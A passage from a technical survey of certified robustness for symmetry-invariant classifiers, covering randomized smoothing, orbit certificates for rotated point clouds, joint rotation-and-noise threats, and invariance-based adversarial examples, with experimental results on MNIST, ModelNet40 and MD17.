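At these two points p_min is 0.5, because any majority at X is also a majority at X′. It rises quickly away from them. For large ‖X‖, the squared aligned distance is close to ‖Δ‖² − (ε₂/‖X‖)², so for a given ‖Δ‖ the gain depends on the ratio ε₂/(‖X‖‖Δ‖), which is 1 for a small pure rotation. When ‖Δ‖ = σ, the black-box certificate needs p = 0.84. A ratio of 0.5 lowers this only to 0.81, while 0.9 lowers it to 0.67 and 0.99 to 0.56.

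### Cloud sizes and noise levels on real data

Whether the stronger certificate matters in practice therefore depends mostly on how ‖X‖ compares with the σ that a network can tolerate. Schuchardt and Günnemann tested this on two datasets, ModelNet40 and MNIST. They converted each MNIST image, a handwritten digit, to a 2D point cloud. They also merged the classes 6 and 9, since each is roughly the other after a half turn and a rotation-invariant classifier cannot reliably separate them.

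Their models build on PointNet and on DGCNN, which connects each point to its nearest neighbours and recomputes these connections at each layer. The models are made invariant by centring the cloud and averaging over its principal-axis poses (a typical 2D cloud has four). Averaging over all the poses matters for the certificate because an arbitrary rule for picking one pose could give a different pose after a rotation, and the invariance would no longer be exact.

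The paper's main text gives the error level α as 0.001, but an appendix gives it as 0.01. This makes little difference to the results. At σ = 0.2, the largest radius that unanimous votes can certify is 0.64 with α = 0.001 and 0.66 with α = 0.01.

Accuracy stayed above 50% only for σ up to about 0.25. The average norm of a test cloud is 10.67 on MNIST and 19.17 on ModelNet40, so even at σ = 0.25 that is about 43 times σ on MNIST and 77 times σ on ModelNet40. By the estimate above, the tight certificate then increases the radius against scaling on MNIST by about 0.014%.

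The ratio is so large because the norm adds up over all the points, while the noise acts on each point separately. In a ModelNet40 cloud of norm 19.17, the 1,024 points are typically 0.60 from the origin. Noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves each point by 0.43. This badly blurs a chair, although the noise in any one direction of the input space is tiny compared with the cloud's norm.

Sampling turns the small theoretical gain into a small loss. The margin of 0.017 in the last step of the algorithm reduces coverage by about 0.04σ, or 0.009 at σ = 0.2. For an MNIST cloud of average norm and a radius of 0.4, the theoretical gain is only about 0.00004. Shrinking the sampling error in that step alone to the size of the gain would take more than half a billion draws. Running the orbit test alongside avoids the loss, but then nearly all the coverage comes from the orbit test. Schuchardt and Günnemann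 conclude that the tight certificate can offer much stronger guarantees, but that the orbit certificate is a good approximation in practice.

### Scaling an off-centre cloud

On MNIST, the larger improvement against scaling came from adding a second symmetry. At σ = 0.2, the certificate that uses only rotation covers scaling up to a norm of about 0.62, just under the limit set by 10,000 unanimous votes. Adding translation extends this to about 0.8. For a point cloud of average norm, that is an enlargement of 7.5% instead of 5.8%.

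Using translation invariance as well as rotation invariance helps because scaling a point cloud about the origin also moves its centre, unless the centre is at the origin. For example, enlarging a cloud with points at (1, 0) and (3, 0) by 10% moves them to (1.1, 0) and (3.3, 0), a change of norm 0.32. The centre moves by 0.2. Subtracting this shift leaves each point displaced by 0.1, in opposite directions, which is a change of norm 0.14. A certificate that uses only rotation invariance has to count the whole 0.32.

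Enlarging X by a factor 1 + c gives a raw change of c‖X‖ and an aligned change of c‖C(X)‖, where C(X) is the centred cloud. Translation invariance therefore extends the coverage by a factor of ‖X‖/‖C(X)‖. The step from 0.62 to 0.8 is a factor of about 1.3, which corresponds to a cloud whose offset from the origin accounts for about 40% of its squared norm. The factor is 1 for a cloud that is already centred, so the improvement depends as much on how the dataset places its objects as on the certificate. Almost none of the improvement comes from tightness, because the orbit certificate for rotation and translation already removes the shift.

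### How far the evidence goes

These results come from one research group, two datasets and network designs from before 2022. No other group appears to have published a replication, and no one appears to have published the same comparison with newer networks. Schuchardt and colleagues, from the same group, tested permutations rather than rotations, but also compared smoothing with 3DVerifier, a white-box method. By their conversion, 3DVerifier proves PointNet robust to changes averaging 0.959 after the best pairing of points, more than the 0.8 that smoothing reached, but it cannot handle DGCNN.

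A newer ModelNet40 experiment uses more noise. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) compares its method, FreqCert, with ordinary randomized smoothing at σ = 0.5, which it describes as a reasonable trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness. If its clouds are scaled like those of 2022, their average norm is still 38 times σ, and the 2D estimate of the stronger certificate's gain is about 0.02%.

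Newer networks could raise certified accuracy, but the tight rotation certificate would be worthwhile only if they tolerated far more noise. The gap between the two certificates depends on the network only through p and the σ it tolerates. By the 2D estimate, a 1% gain against scaling requires σ to be about a fifth of the input's norm. On ModelNet40 that would mean σ = 3.8, more than ten times the size of a typical coordinate.

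## A symmetry transformation combined with bounded noise

An attacker can both turn an object and change its shape, for example by tilting a laser scanner and sticking something small to the object in front of it. Tilting the scanner moves every measured point, while the attachment shifts only a few. The tilt is a change of large norm, and the black-box certificate covers only changes of small norm, so it fails against the combination. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic et al., 2020) uses such combinations to model an attacker who attempts an exact rotation and gets it slightly wrong.

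### The joint threat

Let r be the certified radius at X, and let the smoothed classifier f be invariant under a group. The attacker chooses any group element t and any matrix Δ with ‖Δ‖ < r, and submits

X′ = t∘(X + Δ).

The prediction cannot change, because

f(t∘(X + Δ)) = f(X + Δ) = y*.

As in the proof of the orbit certificate, the first step uses invariance and the second uses the certified ball. Neither step limits t, and even a half turn or a shift of a kilometre uses none of the noise budget r.

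The attacker may also transform the cloud first and add the noise afterwards, so that X′ = t∘X + Δ. For isometries and permutations, this gives the same set of inputs. If t is a rotation with matrix R, then

XRᵀ + Δ = (X + ΔR)Rᵀ,

and ‖ΔR‖ = ‖Δ‖ because R preserves lengths. Noise added after a rotation is therefore a rotated version of noise with the same norm added before it. For a translation the two orders give the same result outright, and for a permutation one reorders the rows of Δ instead of rotating them. Alternating between turns and noise doesn't help the attacker either. All the turns combine into one, and the certificate holds as long as the norms of the separate noise matrices add up to less than r.

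The earlier quarter-turn example is an attack of this kind. It moved (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (0, 1.1) and (0, −1) by a rotation followed by noise of norm 0.1.

The order of the transformation and the noise does matter when the transformation changes distances. Many pipelines rescale every point cloud to a standard size before classifying it. If the attacker halves the size of the object and then adds noise of norm 0.3, rescaling doubles the noise to 0.6.

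This attacker can reach exactly the inputs in the region B̃ that the orbit certificate covers. Certified accuracy against the joint threat therefore equals ordinary certified accuracy at the same noise norm, so one can read it off the usual curve.

In deployment, the system receives X′ and never sees X, but the certificate still works if one samples around X′. If this gives a radius r and the attacker's noise had a norm below r, then X = t⁻¹∘(X′ − Δ) lies in the region certified around X′, so f returns the same class at X. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) calls this an individual guarantee, in contrast to a distributional guarantee, which is computed in advance on a test set and expected to hold on average for new inputs. The individual guarantee is much harder to obtain for rotated images, because rotation interpolates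 between pixels and turning the image back does not restore the original.

### Rotated noise on point clouds

Schuchardt and Günnemann tested the joint threat on their rotation-invariant networks. For each test cloud, they drew a random Gaussian matrix, scaled it to norm 0.1, added it to the cloud and rotated the result by an angle between 0 and 10 degrees. They rotated 3D clouds about a random axis. The smoothing noise had σ = 0.1. They perturbed each cloud ten times per angle, which gave 100,000 perturbed clouds per angle for the 10,000 MNIST test digits. They counted how often f classified the clean cloud correctly and a certificate guaranteed the same class for the perturbed one.

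This share dropped close to zero at 2 degrees for the black-box certificate but stayed almost constant over the whole range for both gray-box certificates. The tight certificate brought no measurable improvement, as it certified no perturbed cloud that the others could not.

The orbit certificate's curve is nearly flat because the aligned distance does not depend on which rotation the attacker applied. The small variation comes from drawing new noise Δ for each angle. With the same Δ at every angle, the curve would be exactly flat.

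Schuchardt and Günnemann repeated the MNIST experiment with angles up to 90 degrees, σ between 0.05 and 0.2, and noise norms of half, one and two times σ. They then repeated it on ModelNet40 with all three networks. The gray-box results stayed flat throughout. The sampled lower bound of the tight certificate never certified a larger share than the orbit certificate.

These experiments use random rather than adversarial noise, but this makes little difference to the orbit certificate. Alignment barely reduces the norm of random noise, so a random Δ of norm 0.1 is nearly as hard to certify as the worst Δ of that norm.

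### Why two degrees are enough

In the plane, a rotation by an angle θ moves a cloud by 2‖X‖sin(θ/2). The average MNIST cloud has norm 10.67, so a rotation by 2 degrees moves it by 0.37. The added noise is almost perpendicular to this movement and raises the total change to 0.39. At σ = 0.1, the black-box radius cannot exceed about 0.32, even if all 10,000 votes agree, so it is too small to cover even the rotation alone.

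With this noise, the average cloud reaches the limit at about 1.6 degrees. At 2 degrees, only clouds with a norm below about 9 can pass, and only if the votes are nearly unanimous. ModelNet40 clouds have a larger average norm of 19.17, although points near the rotation axis hardly move. If the points are spread equally in all directions, the average cloud reaches the limit at about 1.1 degrees.

Heavier smoothing noise does not solve the problem. σ can rise only to about 0.25 before the networks' accuracy falls below 50%, and at σ = 0.25 the largest possible radius is 0.8. Rotating the average MNIST cloud by 4.3 degrees moves it that far before the attacker adds any noise, and a quarter turn moves it by 15.

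### Randomizing the angle instead

A network without built-in invariance may change its prediction when the input is rotated. Smoothing can still certify that the prediction stays the same within some range of angles if it adds random noise to the angle instead of the coordinates.

In the method of Fischer and colleagues, the smoothed classifier rotates the input by a random angle β, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and takes a majority vote over many draws. If an attacker has already rotated the input by γ, the total angle is β + γ, which has the same distribution shifted by γ. This is ordinary smoothing of a one-dimensional input, so the prediction holds for every γ below τΦ⁻¹(p). With τ = 30° and p = 0.8, the certificate covers rotations of up to 25°. It does not depend on the norm of the cloud or the number of points.

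The method assumes nothing about the base classifier g, but it requires that rotating by β and then by γ is the same as rotating by β + γ. This holds for point clouds rotated about a fixed axis but fails for images because of interpolation, so Fischer and colleagues add an inner layer of pixel noise that absorbs the interpolation error. They certified half of their test images against rotations of up to 30 degrees on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes.

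Randomizing only the angle gives no protection against added noise. The network might return y* on every rotated copy of X and another class as soon as one point moves slightly. To cover both, one can randomize both, by turning the cloud through a random angle with standard deviation τ and then adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the coordinates. If we describe the noise in coordinates that turn with the cloud, the attack shifts the angle by γ and the noise by a matrix of norm ‖Δ‖. The half-space argument then gives the condition

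(γ/τ)² + (‖Δ‖/σ)² < Φ⁻¹(p)².

Chu, Li and Li (2022), in *TPC*, use a condition of the same form for point clouds that an attacker both turns and twists.

The turn and the noise now share one budget. With τ = 30°, σ = 0.1 and p = 0.95, the certificate covers turns of up to 49 degrees without noise, but only 39 degrees when the attacker also adds noise of norm 0.1. For an invariant classifier, the first term disappears, so the whole budget is available for noise.

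*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) treats a related case, in which the attacker combines a discrete change, such as altering part of a text, with bounded continuous noise. The method randomizes both parts of the input and estimates one probability from the samples. For each allowed discrete change, it then finds the threshold of the worst-case classifier by solving an equation in one unknown. With common ways of randomizing text, the result depends only on the size of the discrete change, so the method doesn't have to check every possible edit. The discrete change usually reduces the guarantee, as the turn does in the condition above.

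### Certified balls around sampled rotations

Rotations in three dimensions do not add up like angles. Turning by 10 degrees about the x-axis and then by 10 degrees about the y-axis is not a 20-degree turn about an axis between them. Chu and colleagues therefore certify general rotations differently, and Li and colleagues use a similar method for images. It has three steps:

1. Choose a finite set of rotations that covers the whole range closely.
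2. Run ordinary smoothing, with Gaussian noise on the coordinates or pixels, on each rotated copy of the input.
3. Check that the same class wins every time, and that each certified radius is larger than the greatest distance M between any rotated input in the range and its nearest sampled copy.

This gives a chain of overlapping balls along part of the orbit. The orbit certificate covers the entire orbit from a single run, with no loss from gaps between samples.

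The sampled method can also cover added noise. If the smallest radius is r, then r − M is left over for Δ. Li and colleagues tested rotations combined with brightness changes and with noise of norm up to 0.05. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they certified 61.4% of test images against rotations of up to 30 degrees and brightness changes of up to 20%. Adding the noise lowered this to 55.2%. On ImageNet, the figure fell from 26.8% to 26.6%. None of the five earlier methods they compared could handle all three changes together. An undefended CIFAR-10 network got 0.4% of images right when an adaptive attack used all three.

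The noise in this experiment is very small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change of norm 0.05 spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.0009, a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The method also takes many network runs. In the setting for which Li and colleagues report computing times, they sampled 556 angles per CIFAR-10 image, with up to 10,000 noisy copies at each angle. They stop early wherever the result is already clear, which saves much of this work.

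General 3D rotations take even more computation, because the samples have to cover a range of axes as well as angles. In the certificate of Chu and colleagues, the permitted spacing between samples is inversely proportional to the norm of the cloud, and doubling the largest angle takes about eight times as many sampled rotations. They certified 78.5% of their test clouds against all rotations of up to 5 degrees, 69.2% up to 10 degrees and 55.5% up to 15 degrees. In a separate test of added noise, they certified 70.8% of the clouds at norm 0.1.

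These percentages come from a PointNet with 64 points per cloud. The invariant networks of Schuchardt and Günnemann use 1,024 points and different noise levels, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The guarantees differ more clearly in range, since the orbit certificate covers every three-dimensional rotation, together with noise, for each cloud it certifies.

### White-box verification of rotations

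White-box methods, which track a set of inputs through the layers of a network, can also certify rotations. The verifier encloses all inputs that a range of rotations can produce in a simpler, somewhat larger set, and starts from that set. DeepG3D (Lorenz et al., 2021) does this for point clouds using linear bounds on the coordinates.

Chu and colleagues compared their smoothing method with DeepG3D on ModelNet40, using 64-point networks. They calculated DeepG3D's certified accuracy from its published results. A dash marks a setting that DeepG3D could not handle.

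| Transformation | Range | Smoothing | DeepG3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about one fixed axis | ±60° | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| Rotation about one fixed axis | ±180° | 81.3% | – |
| Rotations about three axes in turn | ±5° each | 69.2% | 49.6% |
| Shear | 0.03 | 83.4% | 59.8% |
| Twist | ±20° | 83.8% | 20.3% |
| Twist | ±180° | 64.3% | – |

For rotations of up to 60 degrees about one axis, the verifier nearly matches smoothing. Smoothing also covers ±180 degrees, which is every rotation about that axis, although the network has no built-in invariance. Chu and colleagues achieve this by training the network on randomly transformed point clouds.

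The verifier's bounds get looser as the number of points in the cloud grows, especially in pooling layers. With 1,024 points, DeepG3D certified 32.3% of clouds against rotations of 3 degrees about one axis, compared with 90.5% for smoothing.

White-box methods for images weaken similarly as the range grows. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the DeepG verifier certified 62.5% of CIFAR-10 images against rotations of up to 10 degrees but only 10.6% against rotations of up to 30 degrees. Their own method certified 70.6% and 63.6%, respectively. *GSmooth* (2022) calls the performance of deterministic methods on realistic datasets unsatisfactory, and criticizes the smoothing methods of Fischer and colleagues and of Li and colleagues as limited to simple transformations that are easy to analyse.

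### The noise part still has to be earned

For an invariant network, the joint guarantee is limited by the network's behaviour under noise, which invariance doesn't automatically improve. Schuchardt and Günnemann cite two studies in which training against norm-bounded attacks made networks less robust to transformations such as rotation, and training against such transformations made them less robust to norm-bounded attacks. Neither study tested networks that are invariant by design. A third study they cite found that translation invariance can make image classifiers less robust.

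*Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) tested ten point cloud architectures but did not compute certificates. It also retrained all ten to give perturbed copies of a cloud similar internal representations. Where there was room for improvement, this helped only against the kinds of corruption targeted in training. Training only on rotated clouds is therefore unlikely to make a network robust to noise.

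The orbit certificate accounts for how well the network handles noise, because it estimates p by running the network on noisy copies of the input. An invariant network that handles noise badly gets a small radius. The certificate would still cover every rotation, but only combined with very little added noise.

### Changes that no rotation can undo

Some attacks change the shape of an object on a large scale. A shear pushes each point sideways in proportion to its height. A twist turns each point about the vertical axis by an angle proportional to its height, and a taper makes the object wider towards one end. All three change the distances between points, so no isometry can undo them. The orbit certificate therefore covers them only if the perturbation left after alignment is smaller than r.

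Combining a rotation with bounded noise allows small shears but not large twists. Take a ModelNet40 cloud of average norm whose points spread equally in all directions. A shear of 0.03, which moves a point at height 1 by 0.03, changes the cloud by about 0.33. The best rotation reduces this to about 0.23, so a radius of 0.3 would be enough. A twist of 20 degrees per unit of height changes the cloud by about 1.9, and rotation hardly reduces this because the top and bottom turn in opposite directions. The remaining change is well above 0.8, the largest possible radius at σ = 0.25.

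The two approaches can work together because the orbit certificate can start from any certified set. Suppose the base classifier is invariant under rotations about the vertical axis and is smoothed with random twists about the same axis. The order of twisting and rotating doesn't affect the resulting cloud, so the smoothed classifier is still invariant. A certificate for twists of up to 50 degrees then extends to their combinations with every rotation about the axis. Without invariance, Chu and colleagues certified 76.9% of clouds against twists of up to 50 degrees combined with rotations of up to 5 degrees.

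Attackers can also add or delete points. The matrix X′ then has a different number of rows from X, so the difference Δ = X′ − X is undefined. PointGuard (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) addresses this threat by classifying many random subsets of the points and taking a majority vote.

For example, suppose each subset contains 16 of 1,024 points, and the attacker replaces 10 points. A random subset avoids all 10 with probability 0.85, so the attack can lower the vote share of y* by at most 0.15. If y* had more than 0.65 of the vote, it keeps its majority, however far the attacker moved those 10 points. Gaussian smoothing cannot give this guarantee, because moving a single point far enough exceeds any certified radius.

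Voting over subsets also preserves rotation invariance. Rotating the cloud only rotates each random subset, and an invariant network returns the same class for a subset before and after rotation. The orbit certificate therefore extends the guarantee to 10 replaced points combined with any rotation of the whole cloud.

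## When the invariance assumption holds, and how far it extends

Every certificate that uses a symmetry assumes that g(t∘Z) = g(Z) for all transformations t in the group and all inputs Z. This equality matters only for noisy inputs, because the smoothed classifier never runs g on the clean cloud X, and the proof that smoothing preserves invariance replaces g(t∘W) with g(W) at every noisy copy W. Exceptions to this equality are harmless if the noise lands on them with probability zero, but any others can change the vote.

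### Invariance learned from data

A network can be trained on rotated copies of the data instead of having invariance built in. This encourages the network to give the same answer at the angles and on the objects sampled in training, but its answer can still change elsewhere. The orbit certificate is not valid for such a network. The tight certificates are not valid either, because they minimize over invariant classifiers and g is not invariant.

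Testing random rotations cannot prove that the vote is invariant. If the vote stays the same at 1,000 randomly chosen rotations, this shows with 99.9% confidence only that fewer than 0.7% of all rotations change it, and the attacker chooses the rotation. Rotations that change the vote can also be very rare. For a point cloud of norm 19.17, the ModelNet40 average, with its points spread equally in all directions, smoothing with σ = 0.25 does not rule out a vote share for y* that is 0.8 at almost every rotation but falls to one half at the centre of a patch with a radius of about 1.6 degrees. Such a patch contains about one in a million of all three-dimensional rotations.

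### Rounding and tied axes

Networks that are invariant by design still run on computers that round numbers. The certificate can count small rounding errors as part of the added noise Δ. Near 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so shifting a 1,024-point cloud by 1,000 along each axis and storing the result adds a rounding error matrix of norm at most 0.0017. Near ten million, however, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are one unit apart, so a chair one unit wide collapses onto a few positions and no network can recover its shape.

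Δ does not include rounding error inside the network. This error slightly changes the class scores after a rotation, but it can change the predicted class only for noisy copies whose two highest scores are almost equal.

Models that align the cloud's principal axes also may not be exactly invariant when a cloud has the same spread along two axes, as the corners of a square do. Every direction in the plane of those axes is then an equally good axis, and software returns one arbitrary pair. Averaging over both orders and all signs of that pair, as Schuchardt and Günnemann do, does not restore exact invariance, because the pair need not rotate with the cloud.

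Smoothing makes this mostly harmless, because g receives only noisy copies, which have an exact tie with probability zero. Near-ties are also rare. If a cloud of average ModelNet40 size has equal spread along two axes, measured by the sum of squared coordinates along each, noise at σ = 0.25 typically separates the two sums by about 11. By a rough calculation, the gap is below 0.01 in fewer than one noisy copy in a million. Rounding barely moves the axes when the gap is larger than that.

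### Allowing for a known error rate

Schuchardt and colleagues leave certificates for "almost equivariant" models to future work. A simple one takes a few lines to derive. Suppose that applying t changes g's output on at most a fraction δ of the noisy copies W of X. Rotating a noisy copy of X gives a noisy copy of t∘X, so

Pr[g(t∘W) = y*] ≥ Pr[g(W) = y*] − Pr[g(t∘W) ≠ g(W)] ≥ p − δ.

The class probability at t∘X is therefore at least p − δ, and the certified radius there is at least σΦ⁻¹(p − δ). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the radius falls from 0.42 to 0.40 if δ is 0.01, to 0.34 if δ is 0.05, to 0.26 if δ is 0.1, and to 0 if δ is 0.3. Rounding inside the network should reduce the radius by far less than any of these amounts.

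This bound is unnecessary for a single t, because one could sample directly around t∘X. It helps only if one δ holds for every t, which is hard to establish. Sampling gives δ for the rotations tried, or an average over random rotations, but neither bounds the worst case. One could cover the gaps with certified balls around sampled rotations, as Chu and colleagues do, but the samples have to lie close together. For the average ModelNet40 cloud, about 500 rotated copies are enough to bring every rotation about one axis within a distance of 0.1 of a copy. Covering all three-dimensional rotations this closely takes at least 72 million copies, each requiring 10,000 runs of the network.

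A better repair changes the smoothing instead of measuring the error. For each noisy copy, draw a rotation R uniformly from all rotations, apply it to the input, add Gaussian noise E, and run g. The probability of y* is then

Pr[g(R∘X + E) = y*].

Replacing X by t∘X only replaces R by the composition of R and t, which is also uniformly distributed, so the smoothed classifier is exactly invariant for any g. The radius formula still holds. Gaussian noise has the same distribution after a rotation, so the probability above is the average of Pr[g(R∘Z) = y*] over noisy copies Z of X. The Neyman-Pearson argument applies to any function with values between 0 and 1, not only to deterministic classifiers. The certified radius is therefore σΦ⁻¹(p), with p now averaged over all poses.

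This method is the limit of the previous section's random-angle smoothing, where every angle is equally likely and the attacker's rotation uses none of the budget. It needs no extra network runs, and one confidence bound on p covers all rotations. It suits networks trained on rotated copies. But if the network recognizes a chair in only 60% of poses, p cannot be much above 0.6 unless the network also guesses correctly in the others. The method also works for permutations, but not for translations, which centring the cloud handles exactly.

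### Symmetries of a pixel grid

Schuchardt and Günnemann note that their 2022 paper does not cover planar images. The orbit certificate fills part of this gap if the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels. As Schuchardt and colleagues point out, a quarter turn of a square image only permutes its pixels. Mirror flips and cyclic shifts, in which columns that leave on the right re-enter on the left, do the same. The certificate therefore applies to these transformations as it does to reordering the points of a cloud.

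For a 32 × 32 image, quarter turns and flips give 8 arrangements, and combining them with all cyclic shifts gives 8,192. To test a perturbed image X′, one can compute the distance from each of its arrangements to X and keep the smallest. Averaging a classifier's class scores over the 8 turns and flips of its input makes any classifier invariant under them.

A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, but its design usually doesn't guarantee invariance under every shift, because most such networks discard positions between layers. If a network wraps around at the borders, reduces a 224 × 224 image to a 7 × 7 grid and then averages, its design guarantees invariance only under shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in each direction, which are 49 of the 50,176 cyclic shifts. The certificate is still valid for this smaller group.

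An ordinary shift, where the camera moves and new scenery appears at the edge, is not a cyclic shift and has no inverse, because the shifted image no longer contains the scenery that left the frame. For an object on a blank background, the two shifts give the same image as long as the object stays inside the frame.

Rotations by other angles need interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones. In one dimension, a half-pixel shift replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its left neighbour, so the row 0, 1, 0, 0 becomes 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. A second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, whereas shifting the original row by one full pixel gives 0, 0, 1, 0. Because two half-pixel shifts do not equal a full one, the interpolated shifts do not form a group, and the row has no orbit under them. Likewise, two interpolated turns of 45 degrees do not make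 a quarter turn. Averaging also shrinks the noise, so a turned noisy image is not distributed like a noisy copy of the turned image.

Exact invariance under such steps would also be undesirable. Repeating the half-pixel shift blurs any row towards a flat one with the same average brightness. If a smoothed classifier were invariant under the step, it would return the same class for a row and all of its blurred versions. Its class probabilities vary continuously, so the flat row would also get that class, unless the vote there is tied. Without a tie, all rows with the same average brightness would therefore get the same class.

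Certificates for interpolated rotations must therefore come from transformation-specific smoothing or from sampled angles. The orbit certificate can extend them, because rotating an image by 120 degrees gives exactly the same result as rotating it by 30 degrees and then by another 90. If the smoothed classifier is invariant under quarter turns, a certificate for rotations of up to 30 degrees covers every angle within 30 degrees of a multiple of 90, which is two-thirds of the circle. A certificate for rotations of up to 45 degrees would cover the whole circle.

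### Symmetries that the task does not have

A rotation-invariant classifier returns the same class for a handwritten 6 and for the same drawing upside down, which people read as a 9. If that class is 6, the orbit certificate for the 6 also covers the 9. The certificate is correct because the prediction stays the same, but the classifier mislabels the 9. Certified accuracy does not reveal this error because it checks the label only at the clean input. In Schuchardt and Günnemann's MNIST experiments, merging the two classes avoided the problem. Rotation invariance does not suit digits, but it does suit some image tasks, such as outlining cell nuclei, an example from Schuchardt and colleagues.

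A classifier that is exactly invariant to small rotations at every input is invariant to all rotations, because small rotations compose into large ones. For example, six 30-degree rotations turn a 6 into a 9, so a point cloud classifier that is invariant to rotations of up to 30 degrees must give both the same class. Certifying robustness only within a range of angles requires a method that lets the prediction change outside that range, such as smoothing with a random angle of limited spread.

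The same kind of error can occur without any built-in symmetry. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) describe models that have become too insensitive to changes that matter, so a small change can alter the true class but not the model's prediction. They distinguish this from the familiar failure, in which a small change alters the prediction but not the true class.

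They tested this on an MNIST classifier with a proven accuracy of 87% under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, where 0 is black and 1 is white. They made 100 altered digits within this limit with an algorithm and 50 by hand, and asked 40 people to label digits from these sets. The classifier kept the original label on 96% of the algorithm's images, but it agreed with the people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade images. The proof was correct, but the region it covered included digits that people read differently from the originals.

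The region in this experiment was very large. A change of 0.4 in each of the 784 pixels has norm 11.2, while 10,000 unanimous votes at σ = 1 certify a radius of 3.2. Ordinary smoothing radii are therefore less exposed to this problem, but a change to a few pixels can have a small norm and still turn one digit into another. The orbit extension adds inputs at any distance the symmetry allows, so its correctness depends on whether the task has that symmetry.

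An ideal distance would never put an input of another class closer to X than an input of the same class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could use it to classify any input by its nearest labelled neighbour. Symmetries give us part of this distance without our having to solve the task. For example, we know that turning a chair doesn't change its class, even if we have no classifier that recognizes chairs.

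In their experiments, models trained against small rotations and shifts combined with pixel noise agreed with people more often than models trained against noise alone. But those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network.

Later work has confirmed the trade-off but found that it can be reduced somewhat. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained an MNIST network against ordinary attacks, which raised its accuracy on attacked images from 0 to 88.9%. Its accuracy on the handmade digits of Tramèr and colleagues fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of image gave 79% on attacked images and 71% on the handmade digits. The researchers also found that the earlier algorithm often mislabels the images it makes, so they used labels from people instead. The wrong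 labels affect anyone who trains on the algorithm's output, but not the 63% and 12% above, which compare the classifier with human labels. Each robustness figure is based on only 100 images.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the same problem at a much smaller and more common limit, 8/255 per colour value on CIFAR-10. Their best network classified 74% of attacked images correctly. In a small study, people classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because roughly one in ten no longer fitted its original label. If a certificate guaranteed the original class over the whole permitted range, the classifier would be certain to misclassify such an image.

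A robust model does not necessarily categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and collected judgements from 60 people. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. This follows largely from the design, since a person choosing between two classes agrees with exactly one of the two models. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had no role in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images were artificial and chosen to be contentious, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs.

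### Outputs that should change with the input

Some predictions should change when the input is transformed. If a molecule rotates, the force on each atom should rotate with it, and if someone renumbers the nodes of a network, the list of predicted node labels should be reordered to match. For these tasks, a certificate that the output stays constant would show that the model is wrong.

Schuchardt and colleagues define robustness for such equivariant tasks. Their input distance is the aligned distance, so an attacker may apply any transformation t from the group at no cost, along with a change of size at most ε. To compare outputs, one first undoes t on the output. The prediction f(X) is robust if

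d( f(X), t⁻¹∘f(t∘X′) ) ≤ c

for every t in the group and every X′ within ε of X, where d measures the difference between two outputs and c is the tolerated change. For a classifier, undoing t does nothing and c is 0, which gives back the guarantee for invariant models.

Suppose the force on an atom is (1, 0) and the molecule rotates a quarter turn counter-clockwise. The correct force is now (0, 1), so a model that still returns (1, 0) is wrong. Under the definition, this counts as an error because rotating the output back gives (0, −1), which is 1.41 away from the original force. Comparing the outputs using whichever rotation best aligns them would miss the error, since some rotation always takes (1, 0) to the correct force.

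If f is equivariant, then t⁻¹∘f(t∘X′) = t⁻¹∘t∘f(X′) = f(X′), so t drops out of the condition, leaving ordinary robustness to changes of size ε. Any existing certificate for an equivariant model therefore also covers every transformation in the group. The 2026 guarantee for learned world models, described earlier, uses the same step.

The group in this definition contains the task's symmetries, which may differ from the model's. For digits it would include shifts but not rotations, even if the network also ignored rotations, so the guarantee would not extend from a 6 to a 9. The definition also applies to models without the task's symmetry, but the shortcut does not. Schuchardt and colleagues note that non-equivariant models such as vision transformers perform better on some tasks.

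For smoothing to preserve equivariance, both the noise and the way the outputs are combined must respect the symmetry. A smoothed regression model often returns the median of each output coordinate over the noisy copies, which is not rotation-equivariant. For example, if three copies give (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the median is (0, 0), but rotating the outputs by 45 degrees, taking the median of each coordinate and rotating the result back gives (0.5, 0.5). Schuchardt and colleagues instead use center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein introduced in 2021. It returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the output distribution, and this ball rotates with the outputs. Taking the mean also preserves equivariance, but its certificate requires outputs within known bounds.

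### Forces on molecules

Schuchardt and colleagues certified force predictions on MD17, which consists of eight datasets, each with many configurations of one molecule. The task is equivariant under rotations, translations and permutations of the atoms, so the distance between inputs is measured after the best combined alignment. They smoothed three networks with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 femtometre and certified changes of up to 2 femtometres. The table gives ranges over the eight molecules, in kilocalories per mole per ångström.

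| Network | Average test error | Average certified change in the forces |
|---|---|---|
| DimeNet++ | 0.19 to 0.74 | 2 to 13 times smaller than the test error |
| SchNet | 0.51 to 1.89 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| SphereNet | 0.45 to 1.4 | 0.35 to 1.61 |

SphereNet is more accurate than SchNet on clean configurations, but its guarantees are weaker by more than a factor of ten, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to how strong a certificate will be.

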